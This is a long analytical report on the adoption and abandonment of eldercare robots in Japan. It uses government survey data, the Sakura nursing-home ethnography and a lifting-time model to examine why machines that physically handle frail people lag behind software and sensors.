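# Eldercare robots in Japan and Europe and the lag in automating physical work

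## What is a care robot, and why watch eldercare?

Care robots are machines that help frail older people with daily life, or that help the staff who look after them. They range from motorised frames that take strain off a worker's back to bed sensors that send an alert to a phone. The Japanese government has promoted them since 2012, and several European countries have run trials and purchase programmes. The motive is much the same everywhere, as more people need care each year and too few want to do the work at the wages on offer.

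AI systems do a growing share of mental work, and forecasters disagree about how soon machines will do a comparable share of physical work. Japan has spent more than a decade trying to automate one physical job, eldercare, and has surveyed care providers along the way, which gives us a record to check the forecasts against.

### A care worker's tasks

Nursing home residents in Japan need a lot of help. In 857 homes surveyed in 2017, more than 60% of residents were in the two most dependent of the country's five care levels (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*).

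A worker on the morning shift sits a resident up, swings her legs over the side of the bed and moves her into a wheelchair, taking some or all of her weight. The worker then takes her to the toilet, turns her round, lowers her clothes, wipes her and dresses her again, or changes her nappy if she can't use a toilet. Some residents have a bath that day. At meals, staff spoon-feed those who need it and watch that they swallow safely. At night, staff go from room to room checking that nobody has fallen. In between, they write records, hand over to colleagues, carry laundry and talk to people.

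The last column of this table lists the device types the Japanese government supports for each task, according to the health ministry's *Definitions of the Priority Fields in the Use of Technologies for Long-term Care*.

| Task | Contact with a frail body? | Device types on the official list |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and moving | Yes, and the worker bears weight | Wearable power assist; free-standing lifting device |
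| Walking | Often, to steady the person | Motorised walkers for indoors and outdoors; wearable aid |
| Toileting | Yes | Sensor that predicts or detects urine and stool; movable toilet; device that helps with clothing |
| Bathing | Yes | Device that helps with washing or with getting in and out of the tub |
| Feeding | Yes | Choking detector; nutrition records |
| Night rounds | Only if something is wrong | Bed and room sensors |
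| Records | No | Care software |
| Conversation | No | Communication devices |

Feeding is the exception among the rows because nothing on the list does it, although such machines exist. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) included a meal-assistance robot among its examples in *Robot Development and Use in Care and Medicine* (2019).

Contact matters because frail people are hard to handle safely. They may shift their weight during a lift, their skin tears easily, and those with dementia may not understand what is happening and resist. A bad lift can break a hip, whereas a mistake in a record can wait until someone notices it. Lifting also hurts staff. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 14.3% of the care workers who had quit gave lower back pain as a reason.

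### What Japan counts as a care robot

METI takes its definition of a robot from a 2006 study group report: an intelligent machine with sensors, a control system that makes judgements, and a drive system that moves something. The health ministry repeats those three conditions in *What Is a Care Robot?* but applies the term more broadly. It calls any care device a care robot if the device uses robot technology and either helps the user live independently or lightens the carer's load. One of its examples is a monitoring sensor. A bed sensor that tells staff when a resident gets up meets the first condition and arguably the second, but not the third, because it doesn't move anything.

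Strictly defined, a care robot is a device that senses, decides and acts physically to help a care worker or an older person. Official Japanese counts of care robots also include sensors that only send alerts, which are the most common type counted.

The official list of supported device types has shifted in the same direction. The health ministry and METI published the first version, *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care*, in November 2012. METI's *Basic Research Plan* (2017) for robotic care devices records that the ministry began subsidising developers in fiscal 2013, which is probably why some accounts date the list to that year. The original list covered four areas and five device types. Four of the types acted physically: a wearable device that adds power to a carer's lift, a free-standing lifting device, a motorised walker, and a movable toilet that deals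 with the waste. The fifth was a sensor platform for watching over people with dementia.

The ministries listed eight types in the 2014 edition of *Priority Fields* and thirteen in the 2017 edition. The current version, which METI announced in *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024), has nine areas and sixteen types and has been in use since April 2025. The new areas are functional exercise, eating and nutrition, and support for people with dementia. About half of the sixteen types act physically: two for lifting, three for walking, two for toileting and one for bathing. The others sense, record, advise or converse. The division is not exact, because one of the walking types can be a wearable that only warns its user of a likely fall.

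The ministries also changed the name in 2024, from "robot technology" to "technologies". The official term for the wider category is now "care technology", which the ministries' notice *On the Revision of the Priority Fields* (2024) describes as care robots, information technology and the like. In practice, this includes record-keeping software and other digital tools as well as machines. METI's *Definitions of the Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology* (2017) required a "care-work support" device to share information that came from robotic care equipment. The current definition has no such condition, so ordinary record-keeping software qualifies. This matters when reading the statistics. By late 2025, 56% of residential providers had adopted care-work support, but only 16% had adopted transfer aids, the wearable or free-standing devices that help staff move a person, according to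 the health ministry's *Trends in Care Technology Policy* (2026).

The list also omits some useful things. A sling hoist, which lifts a person in a hanging seat, doesn't count as a free-standing transfer aid. In 2012 the ministries named several tasks for further study, including nappy changing, dressing, bathing and mouth care. Help with getting into the bath was added to the list in 2014, and help with clothing at the toilet in 2017. Nappy changing and mouth care still have no device type of their own.

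### Why Japan is a favourable case

People aged 65 and over made up 29.3% of Japan's population in 2024. The health ministry counted about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022, and it puts the number needed at 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040. Both estimates of need add up the staff that prefectures think they would require to deliver the services municipalities have planned. They don't predict how many people will take the jobs.

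The ministry also expects the population aged 15 to 64 to fall from 75 million in 2020 to 62 million in 2040. Care employed roughly one working-age person in 35 around 2020, and on these projections it would need about one in 23 by 2040. Japan could fill part of the gap with foreign workers, and it has opened routes such as the Specified Skilled Worker visa of 2019, but it long discouraged immigration and has relaxed its policy only gradually.

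The government has therefore set a target of cutting working hours in care by 20% through greater efficiency by 2040. A 20% reduction in the 2.72 million workers needed leaves about 2.18 million, almost exactly the 2022 workforce, so on paper, hitting the target would close the whole gap without extra staff. That is a large saving to expect from technology and reorganisation, and the government is relying heavily on them.

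Care providers in Japan also have a dependable payer, the public long-term care insurance introduced in 2000. Local governments assess each applicant and assign a care level from 1 to 5, and the insurance covers services for that level. The national government sets the same prices for all nursing homes, so they compete on location, convenience and reputation. Non-profit organisations run most of the homes, and Eggleston and colleagues put average occupancy in long-stay homes at about 97%. Homes can therefore count on their income, but they can't charge residents more after buying a better machine.

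The state also requires nursing homes to have at least one direct-care worker, meaning a care worker or a nurse, for every three residents, so a home with 90 residents needs the equivalent of 30 full-time staff. In fiscal 2024 the government relaxed the rule for one class of residential home, the "specified facility". These homes may have 0.9 workers for every three residents, or 27 staff for 90 residents, if they use several kinds of technology and divide tasks among staff more carefully. A home must first try the new arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing and submit data showing that it maintained the quality of care and reduced the burden on staff.

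Most homes employ many more people than the minimum. The health ministry reports an average of 2.0 residents per worker in special nursing homes, where people usually stay for the rest of their lives, and 2.6 in specified facilities. At the average ratio, a special nursing home with 90 residents would have about 45 direct-care staff. An average home could employ fewer workers without breaking the law if it had another way to get the work done.

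Finally, the Japanese government has subsidized both the development and the purchase of robots. It funded development in fiscal 2013, and from 2015 prefectures could use central funds to help providers buy devices. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures were doing so. In 2012, it would have been reasonable to expect machines to take over bodily care first in Japan. Slow progress there is a warning for other countries, but a weaker one than it looks, because some of the delay may come from Japan's price and staffing rules rather than from the machines.

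### The physical automation lag

The physical automation lag is the delay between AI doing a kind of mental work and machines doing comparable shares of physical work. The classic reason to expect one is Moravec's paradox, the observation by Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that when AI laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed. By 1991 his own university had built computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could still produce only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution.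 Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the human brain do this superbly without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people aren't very good at it.

In a nursing home, the argument implies that work requiring more schooling can be easier to automate. A machine can learn fairly easily to write up a resident's records, which takes people years of education, but helping someone out of bed, which almost any healthy adult can learn to do, is hard to automate.

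Moravec thought the gap existed mainly because computers were too slow, and that it would close as they got faster. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he suggested that a broadly competent "universal robot" might arrive by 2010, running at about five billion instructions per second. Ordinary personal computers had passed that speed by then, but the robot had not arrived, so processor speed can't have been the whole problem.

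The lag has two parts. The capability lag lasts until a machine can do the physical task reliably. The deployment lag is the time between a working machine and its routine use in most workplaces. Moravec's 2000 article has an example of each, from industrial robots that carried goods, cleaned floors and patrolled buildings. One generation illustrates deployment lag. The robots did the work, but an expert had to program every route, and they "fizzled commercially", in Moravec's words, once buyers saw what installation cost. A later generation illustrates capability lag. These robots could find their own way around but got confused every few days at best, while customers wanted about six months between mistakes. A successful demonstration would not have revealed this problem. Customers rejected even robots that ran perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. Nursing homes have reason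 to require at least as much reliability from a machine that lifts a person.

The split matters for forecasting because better AI mostly shortens the capability lag. It helps much less when a device already works but costs too much, takes too long to set up or doesn't fit through the bathroom door. Eldercare is a useful case because it has devices at both stages. Bed sensors have worked well enough for years, so the deployment lag explains most of any delay in their spread. Machines that physically handle people may face both lags.

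Economists have a reason to expect the whole delay to be shorter in ageing countries. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in "Demographics and Automation" that middle-aged workers do much of the manual work that machines can replace. When those workers become scarce, they cost more, so employers buy more machines and inventors have more reason to build them. Their evidence comes from industry. Eggleston and colleagues apply the argument to care. They expect automation to come later there than in factories, because fewer of the tasks suit machines, but sooner in old societies than in young ones.

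The argument that a labor shortage encourages automation depends on the shortage raising wages, and in Japanese care that effect has been weak. Care workers earned 965 yen an hour on average in 2017, only 7% above the average minimum wage, even though the ratio of job offers to applicants was about twice the national average. Because the government fixes what homes can charge, the shortage has led more to unfilled jobs than to higher pay, which weakens the incentive to buy a machine.

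Eggleston and colleagues also expected strenuous tasks such as lifting to be among the first that homes automated. Moravec's reasoning suggests the opposite, since lifting a frail person depends on perception, balance and touch. In the 2017 survey, 14.9% of homes had monitoring devices and 7.7% had transfer aids.

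## How many Japanese care providers use robots, and which kinds?

In autumn 2025, nearly half of the residential and short-stay providers that answered a government survey had a monitoring device, such as a bed sensor, and about one in six had a transfer aid. Most of the transfer aids were not robots in the strict sense. The government also reports that about 90% of special nursing homes have adopted care technology, but that figure includes software and staff headsets.

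### The 2025 survey

The health ministry sent questionnaires to 19,606 providers of 22 types of care service between September and November 2025, and 6,875 replied (35.1%). It had chosen 13,113 of the providers at random within each type of service and added 6,493 that already claimed payments linked to technology. The ministry left the added group out of its adoption rates because including it would have inflated them. The rates below are therefore based on 4,502 replies. Each is the share of providers that have installed at least one device of a given type.

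| Device type | Contact with the resident's body | Residential and short-stay (2,565 replies) | Day services (785) | Visiting services (1,152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-work support, mostly record-keeping software | None | 56.4% | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Monitoring devices | None, or a sensor in the bed | 47.2% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Headsets and other tools for staff to talk to each other | None | 22.3% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
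| Communication devices for residents | Little or none | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Mobility aids | Steady a person who is walking | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Toileting aids | Varies, from a sensor to help with clothing | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Transfer aids | Take some or all of the person's weight | 15.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Bathing aids | Support the person in or into the bath | 26.2% | 14.7% | 2.2% |

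Four other types, among them nutrition software and wearable sensors, had rates between 1.3% and 9.6% in residential and short-stay services.

Robots that involve more physical contact are generally less common. Software and sensors are in about half of residential providers, while mobility and toileting aids are in fewer than one in twenty. Few visiting services use anything except software and communication tools for staff. A sensor that alerts an on-site night team is less useful when staff visit clients one at a time, and the visiting group includes care managers' offices, which arrange care and do no lifting.

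Only 2.9% of residential providers have a communication device, even though these devices don't need to touch anyone, so avoiding contact isn't enough for wide adoption. Software and sensors help with records and night rounds, which every home has to do, while a talking robot mostly adds an activity.

The ministry also asked about equipment outside its official list. Of all 6,875 respondents, 8.4% had generative AI or similar tools, such as software that writes up meetings. Commercial cleaning robots were used by 3.4% and meal-carrying robots by 0.6%. Of the same respondents, 3.8% had a mobility aid and 2.3% a toileting aid, although the government had been promoting both since 2012 and generative AI had been widely available for only about three years. The low figures for cleaning and meal robots suggest that contact with frail people isn't the only thing that slows physical automation in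 care.

### Bathing aids

Bathing aids break the pattern. They work on or around a wet, undressed resident, and 26.2% of residential and short-stay providers have one.

The ministry defines bathing-support robots only as devices that support care and movement during bathing, and it didn't ask providers which machines they had. Many are probably mechanical baths, which Japanese nursing homes have used for decades. These machines lower a resident on a chair or stretcher into the tub, or raise the tub around them. The survey's prices and dates fit that explanation. Providers paid about 3.3 million yen per machine on average, and 21% of those that gave a date had installed their first before 2011, when there was no official list of care robots.

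A mechanical bath moves a person, but a worker decides when and how, so it isn't a care robot under the strict definition. Nursing home managers seem to have taken the same view in the past, leaving mechanical baths out when asked about robots. Judging by installation dates, roughly 11% of residential providers already had a bathing aid by the end of 2015, but in the 2017 data that Eggleston and colleagues analysed, only 5.3% of nursing homes reported any robot that helped residents with moving, toileting or bathing.

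In the 2025 questionnaire, the ministry's short definitions of mobility aids, and of two of the three kinds of toileting aid, require "robot technology". Its definitions of bathing and transfer aids don't. These two categories have adoption rates of 26% and 16%, against 4% and 2% for the others. Some of the apparent success of machines that handle people is therefore due to the ministry's looser definitions.

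### What the transfer aids are

Of the 903 providers with transfer aids, this time including the added group, 61.2% had a sling lift, or hoist. The ministry's questionnaire counted sling lifts as transfer aids, although the official list leaves them out.

Another 21.3% had assist suits, which are wearable transfer aids. Nearly three-quarters of the providers with suits had unpowered ones, which rely on springs, elastic or similar parts and so have no sensors or automatic control. Of the 903, 45 (5%) reported a suit with a motor or other power source. If the same share holds among residential providers, fewer than 1% of them have a powered suit.

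The questionnaire had no separate box for the free-standing lifting machines that the government had in mind in 2012. At least 158 of the 903 providers reported neither a suit nor a sling lift, and some of these must have a free-standing machine. Some providers that own sling lifts may have one too. The adoption rate for robots that lift people is between 1% and 16%, and probably well below 16%.

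Adoption rates also don't measure how many devices a provider has. Providers with monitoring devices had 30 on average, but only 32.9% of them could watch every resident individually. Since 47.2% of residential providers have such devices, at most about 15% of residential providers can monitor everyone. The share is probably lower, because the 32.9% includes the added group, some of which receive a payment that requires monitoring for all residents. Providers with transfer aids had 3.4 on average. The adoption rates also count providers that have stopped using their devices, including 18.7% of those with transfer aids.

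### Growth since 2016

The earliest figures come from the Care Work Foundation, which surveys care employers every year and added questions about robots in 2016. Using its data, Eggleston and colleagues report that 17.6% of nursing homes used robots of any type in 2016 and 26% in 2017. The foundation surveys a different set of providers each year, so part of the increase may be due to which homes answered. Subsidies for robots were also spreading, and by 2017 about 72% of the homes in the sample were in a prefecture that offered one.

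In the same data, 14.9% of homes had monitoring devices in 2017 and 7.7% had transfer aids. Wearable transfer aids were in 4.7% of homes and free-standing ones in 3.3%, and some homes had both. Communication robots were in 2.8%.

According to the health ministry, 30.0% of residential and short-stay services used monitoring devices in fiscal 2022, and 47.2% did in 2025. The 2017 figure of 14.9% covers only nursing homes, whereas the later ones also include group homes and other small residential services, which tend to have less technology. Use in nursing homes therefore probably grew faster than these figures suggest.

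Little else has clearly grown. Communication devices went from 2.8% to 2.9%. The figures for transfer aids, 7.7% in 2017 and 15.8% in 2025, are hard to compare because the 2025 figure includes sling lifts, while the 2017 researchers separated robots from other equipment. Assist suits are easier to compare. Applying the 21.3% share above to the 15.8% of residential providers gives about 3% with a suit in 2025, most of them unpowered, compared with 4.7% of nursing homes that had a wearable aid in 2017. The mix of providers differs, so this doesn't prove a decline, but it gives no evidence that wearable lifting robots have spread.

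The largest reported increase is in record-keeping software, from 10.2% of residential and short-stay providers in fiscal 2022 to 56.4% in 2025. Most of that rise is probably not real. The ministry also asked providers when they first installed the software, and 54% of those that gave a year named one before 2021. Even if every provider that left the year blank installed it in 2021 or later, 44% of adopters, or about a quarter of residential providers, would have had it before 2021. That is more than double the 10.2% reported for fiscal 2022.

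The most likely explanation is that the 2022 question was narrower, because the official definition of care-work support did not yet include ordinary record software. But the ministry prints the two percentages side by side.

The same check supports the figures for monitoring devices. The installation dates imply that 16% to 18% of residential providers had one before 2021, which is consistent with 30.0% in fiscal 2022 and 47.2% in 2025. The increase looks real, at nearly six percentage points a year.

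### "About 90% have care technology"

The health ministry reports that about 90% of special nursing homes and about 85% of geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation for some months after a hospital stay, have adopted at least one technology. A facility counts if it has any device on the official list, a wearable sensor, or communication tools for staff, so a nursing home whose only technology is record software or a smartphone app for care workers would count.

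The same measure is 59.8% for group homes for people with dementia, 38.5% for home-help providers and 27.7% for care managers' offices. The average across all replies is 61.8%, but this overstates the national figure because the ministry sampled less common services more heavily, so that it could report on each, and didn't correct the averages. Special nursing homes account for 11% of the replies but 4% of Japan's care providers, while home-help providers account for 4% of the replies and 17% of providers.

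Weighting each service by its actual number of providers lowers the 61.8% to about 49%. A cruder correction, using only the three groups in the table, lowers the all-service rate for monitoring devices from 28.1% to about 15% and for transfer aids from 9.9% to about 6%. Within residential and short-stay services, the correction lowers the share with any technology only from 76% to 73%.

### How far to trust the figures

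Only 34.3% of the randomly chosen providers replied, and weighting can't correct for those that didn't. To take part, a provider had to log in to a website, download a spreadsheet, fill it in and upload it. Providers that are comfortable with computers were probably more likely to do that, which would inflate the figures for software most of all.

Unlike the survey, billing records cover every provider that claims. In fiscal 2024 the government introduced a monthly payment for residential and short-stay providers that use technology to improve how they work. The lower tier requires at least one of monitoring devices, headsets or similar tools, and record software, while the higher tier requires all three. According to the ministry, 31.9% of special nursing homes claimed the lower tier in August 2025 and 2.8% claimed the higher one. At least 34.7% therefore had some technology and could document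 what they did with it. The share that owns some must be higher, because claiming requires regular committee meetings and yearly data reports. That share lies between about 35% and roughly 90%, and the survey can't narrow the range much.

Fukuoka Prefecture, in south-western Japan, surveyed all 8,193 providers on its register in October and November 2025, and 1,386 (16.9%) replied. The low response rate makes the survey a weak check on the level of adoption, but it is useful for comparing kinds of robot. Of the respondents, 27.6% had a care robot in at least part of their operations, and 73.8% had a robot or information technology. Among the 382 with a robot, 71.5% had one for monitoring or communication and 6.0% had one for toileting. About 20% of all respondents therefore had a monitoring or communication robot. That is close to the national estimate of 15%, given that Fukuoka combined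 two device types and didn't adjust for the mix of services.

In Fukuoka, larger providers were also more likely to have a care robot. Only 6% of those with ten or fewer staff had one, compared with 72% of those with 51 to 100. Among special nursing homes the rate was 77%. Eggleston and colleagues also found that homes with more residents were more likely to adopt robots in 2017. They had predicted this partly because one monitoring system can cover several beds. Japan's many small providers help explain why national rates are so much lower than those for large nursing homes.

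The Care Work Foundation's survey had the highest response rate of the three, about 50%. Its 2017 figures are probably the most reliable measure of how many nursing homes had a device their managers considered a robot, but they are now old.

### The official target

The government wants 50% of providers to have adopted "ICT, care robots and the like" in 2026 and 90% in 2029, up from 29% in 2023. According to the health ministry's *Trends in Care Technology Policy*, the figure comes from applications for a pay-improvement subsidy, in which providers declare what they have done to improve working conditions. It is therefore separate from the survey results, and it covers every type of service.

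A provider can count towards the target with software alone. The weighted survey estimate of 49% suggests that the 2026 target was within reach by late 2025, although the two measures may not match exactly. To reach the 2029 target of 90%, the government would mainly have to persuade home-help providers, care managers' offices and small day centres to adopt the technology. Few of them have much use for a lifting machine, so most of the increase would have to come from software, and Japan could meet the target without installing any more robots that touch residents.

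Software can spread quickly when payments depend on it. The government runs an online system that lets care managers and service providers exchange care plans without fax or post. By the end of December 2025, 10.2% of providers had joined, even though the government had already waived the fee. It then made joining a condition for a wage subsidy, and by the end of May 2026 the share had risen to 45.1%. The ministry counts valid licences, so the increase doesn't show how many providers had begun exchanging plans. The payment rules that took effect in June 2026 require providers to show that they have begun doing so.

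## Why do some care robots end up unused?

Nearly one in five Japanese care providers that have a transfer aid no longer use it, compared with fewer than one in fifty for monitoring devices, according to the health ministry's 2025 survey. Providers may stop using a machine because it takes too long to fetch and fit, the resident who needed it has died, or the staff who knew how to work it have left.

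### How many providers stopped

The ministry asked providers that had acquired each type of device whether they still used it. The share that had stopped varied widely by type.

| Device type | Providers that have one | No longer use it | Average year of first installation | Most common reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication devices | 191 | 18.8% | 2022 | Expected benefit didn't appear |
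| Transfer aids | 903 | 18.7% | 2020 | Expected benefit didn't appear |
| Toileting aids | 156 | 12.8% | 2022 | Expected benefit didn't appear |
| Mobility aids | 262 | 11.8% | 2019 | Intended user was no longer there |
| Bathing aids | 1,499 | 2.7% | 2016 | Intended user was no longer there |
| Monitoring devices | 2,769 | 1.8% | 2020 | Intended user was no longer there |
| Care-work support, mostly record software | 3,803 | 0.3% | 2018 | Staff refused to use it |

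The age of the machines doesn't explain why providers abandon some types more often than others. On average, providers installed their first monitoring devices and their first transfer aids in the same year, but they abandoned the transfer aids ten times as often. Bathing aids are the oldest machines in the table, and providers have dropped very few of them.

Abandonment seems to depend more on how a device fits into a shift than on whether it touches the body. Communication devices have the highest abandonment rate, while bathing aids have one of the lowest. Contact with the body didn't fully explain adoption either. A mechanical bath stays in one room, staff bring residents to it, and everyone needs washing. Sensors and record software also stay where they are. But someone has to fetch a mobile lifting machine or a talking robot, set it up and stay with it, and staff can usually manage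 without it.

The true abandonment rates are probably higher than the table shows. The ministry asked only providers that said they had the device, so a provider that had returned a rented machine or thrown one away could answer "not installed". A provider with five machines counts as a user if one of them is still in service, and the manager who fills in the form may not know that the other four are in a storeroom. The figures also include the added group of providers that already claimed technology-linked payments, which have more reason than most to keep using what they bought. Some non-use may be temporary, though. A home might put a walking aid away when its only user dies and bring it out for the next resident who needs it.

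If residential providers abandon transfer aids at the same rate as the whole sample, only about 13% use one, compared with the 15.8% that have one. For monitoring devices, the same adjustment lowers the share only from 47% to 46%.

An interview in the ministry's full report describes a short-stay service that stopped using its monitoring devices and barely uses its floor lift. The service had installed five monitoring devices, mainly for people near the end of life, but few such people came. Staff had to open a separate browser window to see the readings. Some didn't know which guests had a sensor, and others didn't know the service had sensors. After 18 months nobody used any of them. The service had also bought the floor lift with a subsidy, but staff found it a nuisance to move around. It is now almost unused, and two staff members help each bather. The ministry's profile of the service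 omits both the monitoring devices and the lift, and lists record software as its only technology.

At least 65 of the 169 providers that stopped using their transfer aids had seen some benefit from them. Of the 903 owners, only 62 reported no benefit, and another 42 ticked "other" or left the question blank. Even if all 104 had stopped, the other 65 must have seen a benefit. Providers were probably disappointed that the aids saved less time than they had hoped. Of all owners, 94% had wanted to reduce the strain on staff and 84% said the device had done so, while 54% had wanted to make work more efficient and only 39% saw that happen.

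### The figures on daily use

The ministry's summary of the survey also reports that 82% of users of transfer and mobility aids use them almost every day, but this figure is a poor guide to how often a typical home uses its transfer aid. It comes from only 126 providers, although 720 were still using a transfer aid and 228 a mobility aid. The full report doesn't explain the gap, but judging by the questionnaire's instructions, only providers using both kinds of device could answer. If so, the question left out most homes that had only a lifting machine and kept those most committed to such equipment. Providers with more than one device also answered for the one they used most.

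Even in this group, 30 of the 126 had at least one machine that nobody had used in the previous week. Eighteen of the 30 said the resident it was meant for had gone, and five said staff had refused to use it.

One figure for monitoring devices looks like a data error. The full report lists staff refusal as a reason at 403 of the 406 providers with idle monitors (99.3%). When the ministry asked those 403 why staff had refused, 392 left the answer blank.

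### A trial in one nursing home

The most detailed account of staff turning down care robots is *Robots Won't Save Japan*, a 2023 book by the anthropologist James Wright. Wright told Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that he spent three months with the engineers who ran the government's main care robot project, then seven months in a nursing home called Sakura. He watched how staff worked before the robots came, during the trials, and after the robots were gone. Anne Allison's review of the book says the fieldwork took place between 2016 and 2020 and the trials lasted six weeks.

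The home tried a lifting machine called Hug, a robot seal called Paro that responds to sound and touch, and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation sessions. The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two, although over 80% of them reported back pain. They told Wright that they wanted to care with their own hands and that it was disrespectful to move residents "like a piece of luggage".

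Allison reports that staff objected to the robots, while some residents didn't mind them and others welcomed them, especially Paro. But according to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, residents got little out of Pepper and Paro unless a worker took part too, so the robots didn't free staff for other work.

Wright found that the robots also created work, because staff had to clean, store, maintain and update them and move them around. In the conversation with Danely, he describes workers "caring" for the robot in time they would otherwise have spent talking to residents, which he regards as a form of deskilling. At the end of the trials, the director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, and the home adopted none of them.

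The staff weren't against technology in general. They already kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted to do.

Sakura is one home, and only one of its three robots lifted people. Because it tried the robots without adopting them, the ministry's survey would have recorded it as a home with no care robots, not as a case of abandonment. Wright has some evidence that Sakura wasn't unusual, citing a 2019 study of more than 9,000 eldercare facilities in which about 10% had introduced any care robot. Marshall adds that fewer than half the staff in those places found them useful. The reviewers disagree on some details of Sakura, such as the share of staff with back pain, which Marshall puts at 86% and Allison at 58%.

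The length of the trials is a bigger problem. In the ministry's survey, 46% of the 126 providers using transfer and mobility aids noticed a benefit within three months, while 49% took longer, including 16% that needed a year or more. A six-week trial might therefore have ended before staff could notice a benefit from Hug. However, the surveyed providers had chosen to buy such devices and had kept them, so they may not show how Sakura's staff would have felt after a year. Practice makes a machine quicker to use, but it may not make the machine seem more respectful.

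### One lift, step by step

The survey and the ethnography both suggest that set-up time matters. The table illustrates how much, using assumed, not measured, times for a worker moving a resident from bed to wheelchair with a mobile lifting machine.

| Step | What the worker does | Assumed minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Walks to where the machine is kept, checks the battery, wheels it to the room | 1.5 |
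| Position | Clears space by the bed, brings the machine up to the resident, locks the wheels | 0.5 |
| Attach | Puts a sling or support around the resident and checks it | 1.0 |
| Lift | Raises the resident slowly while watching for pain or fear | 0.5 |
| Move | Turns the machine and lines it up with the wheelchair | 0.5 |
| Release | Lowers the resident and takes off the sling or support | 0.5 |
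| Store | Returns the machine and plugs it in | 1.5 |
| Total | | 6.0 |

Suppose two workers can do a lift by hand in two minutes, which uses four minutes of staff time. If one worker with a machine takes six minutes, the machine halves the number of workers needed but adds two minutes of staff time.

A lift by machine takes six minutes, half of which is spent fetching and storing the machine. If the machine stays beside the bed, the lift takes three minutes, one less than by hand. If a worker fetches it once for several residents in neighbouring beds, each lift takes 3 + 3/*n* minutes, where *n* is the number of lifts per trip. At three lifts per trip, each takes four minutes, the same as lifting by hand. A machine that has to be fetched therefore saves time only when at least four residents are ready to move at once.

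The comparison also depends on how staff would have lifted the resident without the machine. If one worker would have done it alone in two minutes, the machine never saves time, even when it is already at the bedside. If the worker would have needed help from another part of the building and waited two minutes for it, lifting by hand takes six minutes of staff time and the machine breaks even on every trip. One 80-bed nursing home told the ministry that its units usually have a single worker on duty even during the day. In such a home, the alternative to the machine might be a worker lifting alone, which they shouldn't do, or a long wait for a colleague.

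Small differences in the time each lift takes add up because lifting is frequent. Marshall says a resident at Sakura who needed lifting needed it eight times a day. On the assumptions above, fetching the machine every time would add 16 minutes of work per resident per day, while keeping it at the bedside would save 8. With 50 such residents, that is about 13 extra hours a day, or nearly 7 hours saved. Allison gives 400 lifts a day as the average for one worker, but that would mean a lift every 72 seconds in an eight-hour shift. The figure is more plausible as a total for the home, since 400 lifts at eight per resident also implies about 50 residents.

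A provider would need dozens of machines to keep one at every bedside, and the average provider with transfer aids has 3.4. An assist suit avoids trips to fetch a machine, because a worker can put it on once and wear it between lifts. But the worker still does the lifting, so a suit can save little time.

The survey answers fit this picture, although they come from the same 126 providers. Of these, 32% said that fitting the device takes time, and 38% complained about storage space, preparation and upkeep. The machine can save time when one worker does a job that used to take two. While 80% agreed that one worker could now give the help alone, 15% were uneasy about the change. A home that buys a machine but still sends two workers spends extra time on the device without saving any staff time.

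None of this accounts for back injuries among workers, and a home could reasonably accept slower lifting to reduce them. But a worker who still has six residents to get up before breakfast notices the extra minutes immediately and can't see which injuries were prevented.

### Who can use the machine

Some residents are too small, too heavy or too confused for a given machine. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* (Nguyen and Saito, 2025) lists a bed-to-wheelchair robot, Sasuke, that suits people between 140 and 180 cm tall who weigh up to 120 kg. With limits like these, staff have to know which residents can use which machine and lift the rest by hand. A geriatric health facility told the ministry that it decided against buying a transfer aid after watching a demonstration, partly because of the price and partly because not every resident could use it.

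A working robot can also end up unused when the resident it was bought for dies and new residents can't use it. This probably explains why so many providers said that the intended user was no longer there. A home might avoid some of this problem by renting.

A care robot sits idle when nobody on duty knows how to use it, and staff turnover adds to the problem. The average provider in the survey had 32 staff in January 2024, lost about five over the year and hired nearly as many, so roughly one worker in seven is new each year and needs to learn the equipment. Among the 126 users of transfer and mobility aids, 84% had held training sessions. But of those that had taken some step to get more out of their devices, 59% said not everyone could attend in-house training, as might be expected where people work shifts. Of the 126, 43% also found it hard to develop a staff member who could lead the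 changes.

Training before people start work seems no better, though the evidence is thin. Nguyen and Saito studied seven students on a one-year care course in Japan who tried various robots in two 90-minute classes. The college owned none of the robots, so the students had to go to an exhibition hall. Afterwards they named benefits such as preventing back pain, and drawbacks such as cost, discomfort and the risk of injury. Seven students are too few to show how care workers in general would react, but the arrangement suggests that some get little practice with robots.

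The same paper cites a survey by Yokoyama and colleagues of 311 care facilities, 63.1% of which lacked adequate manuals for their equipment. Wearable transfer suits were available in 2.7% of the facilities, and 52.1% had sliding boards, smooth boards for sliding a seated person from bed to chair without lifting. Instead of using a lifting robot, staff can lift by hand or use a sliding board, which has no battery, takes seconds to put in place and can stay by the bed.

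### Homes where use lasted

Most providers keep using the robots they buy, including the 720 that still use a transfer aid. The ministry interviewed some of the more committed providers between October 2025 and February 2026, and several described early problems they had since overcome.

At one residential home, staff strongly opposed the new devices at first, more so than residents' families did. Managers encouraged them to try the devices, and staff now say they couldn't work without the monitoring devices and record software. At another home, staff used the equipment in ways that added to their workload until a committee reviewed its use. That home also had regular maintenance from the manufacturer and a head-office department to call when something broke. A third home let staff rather than managers work out the new routines by trial and error.

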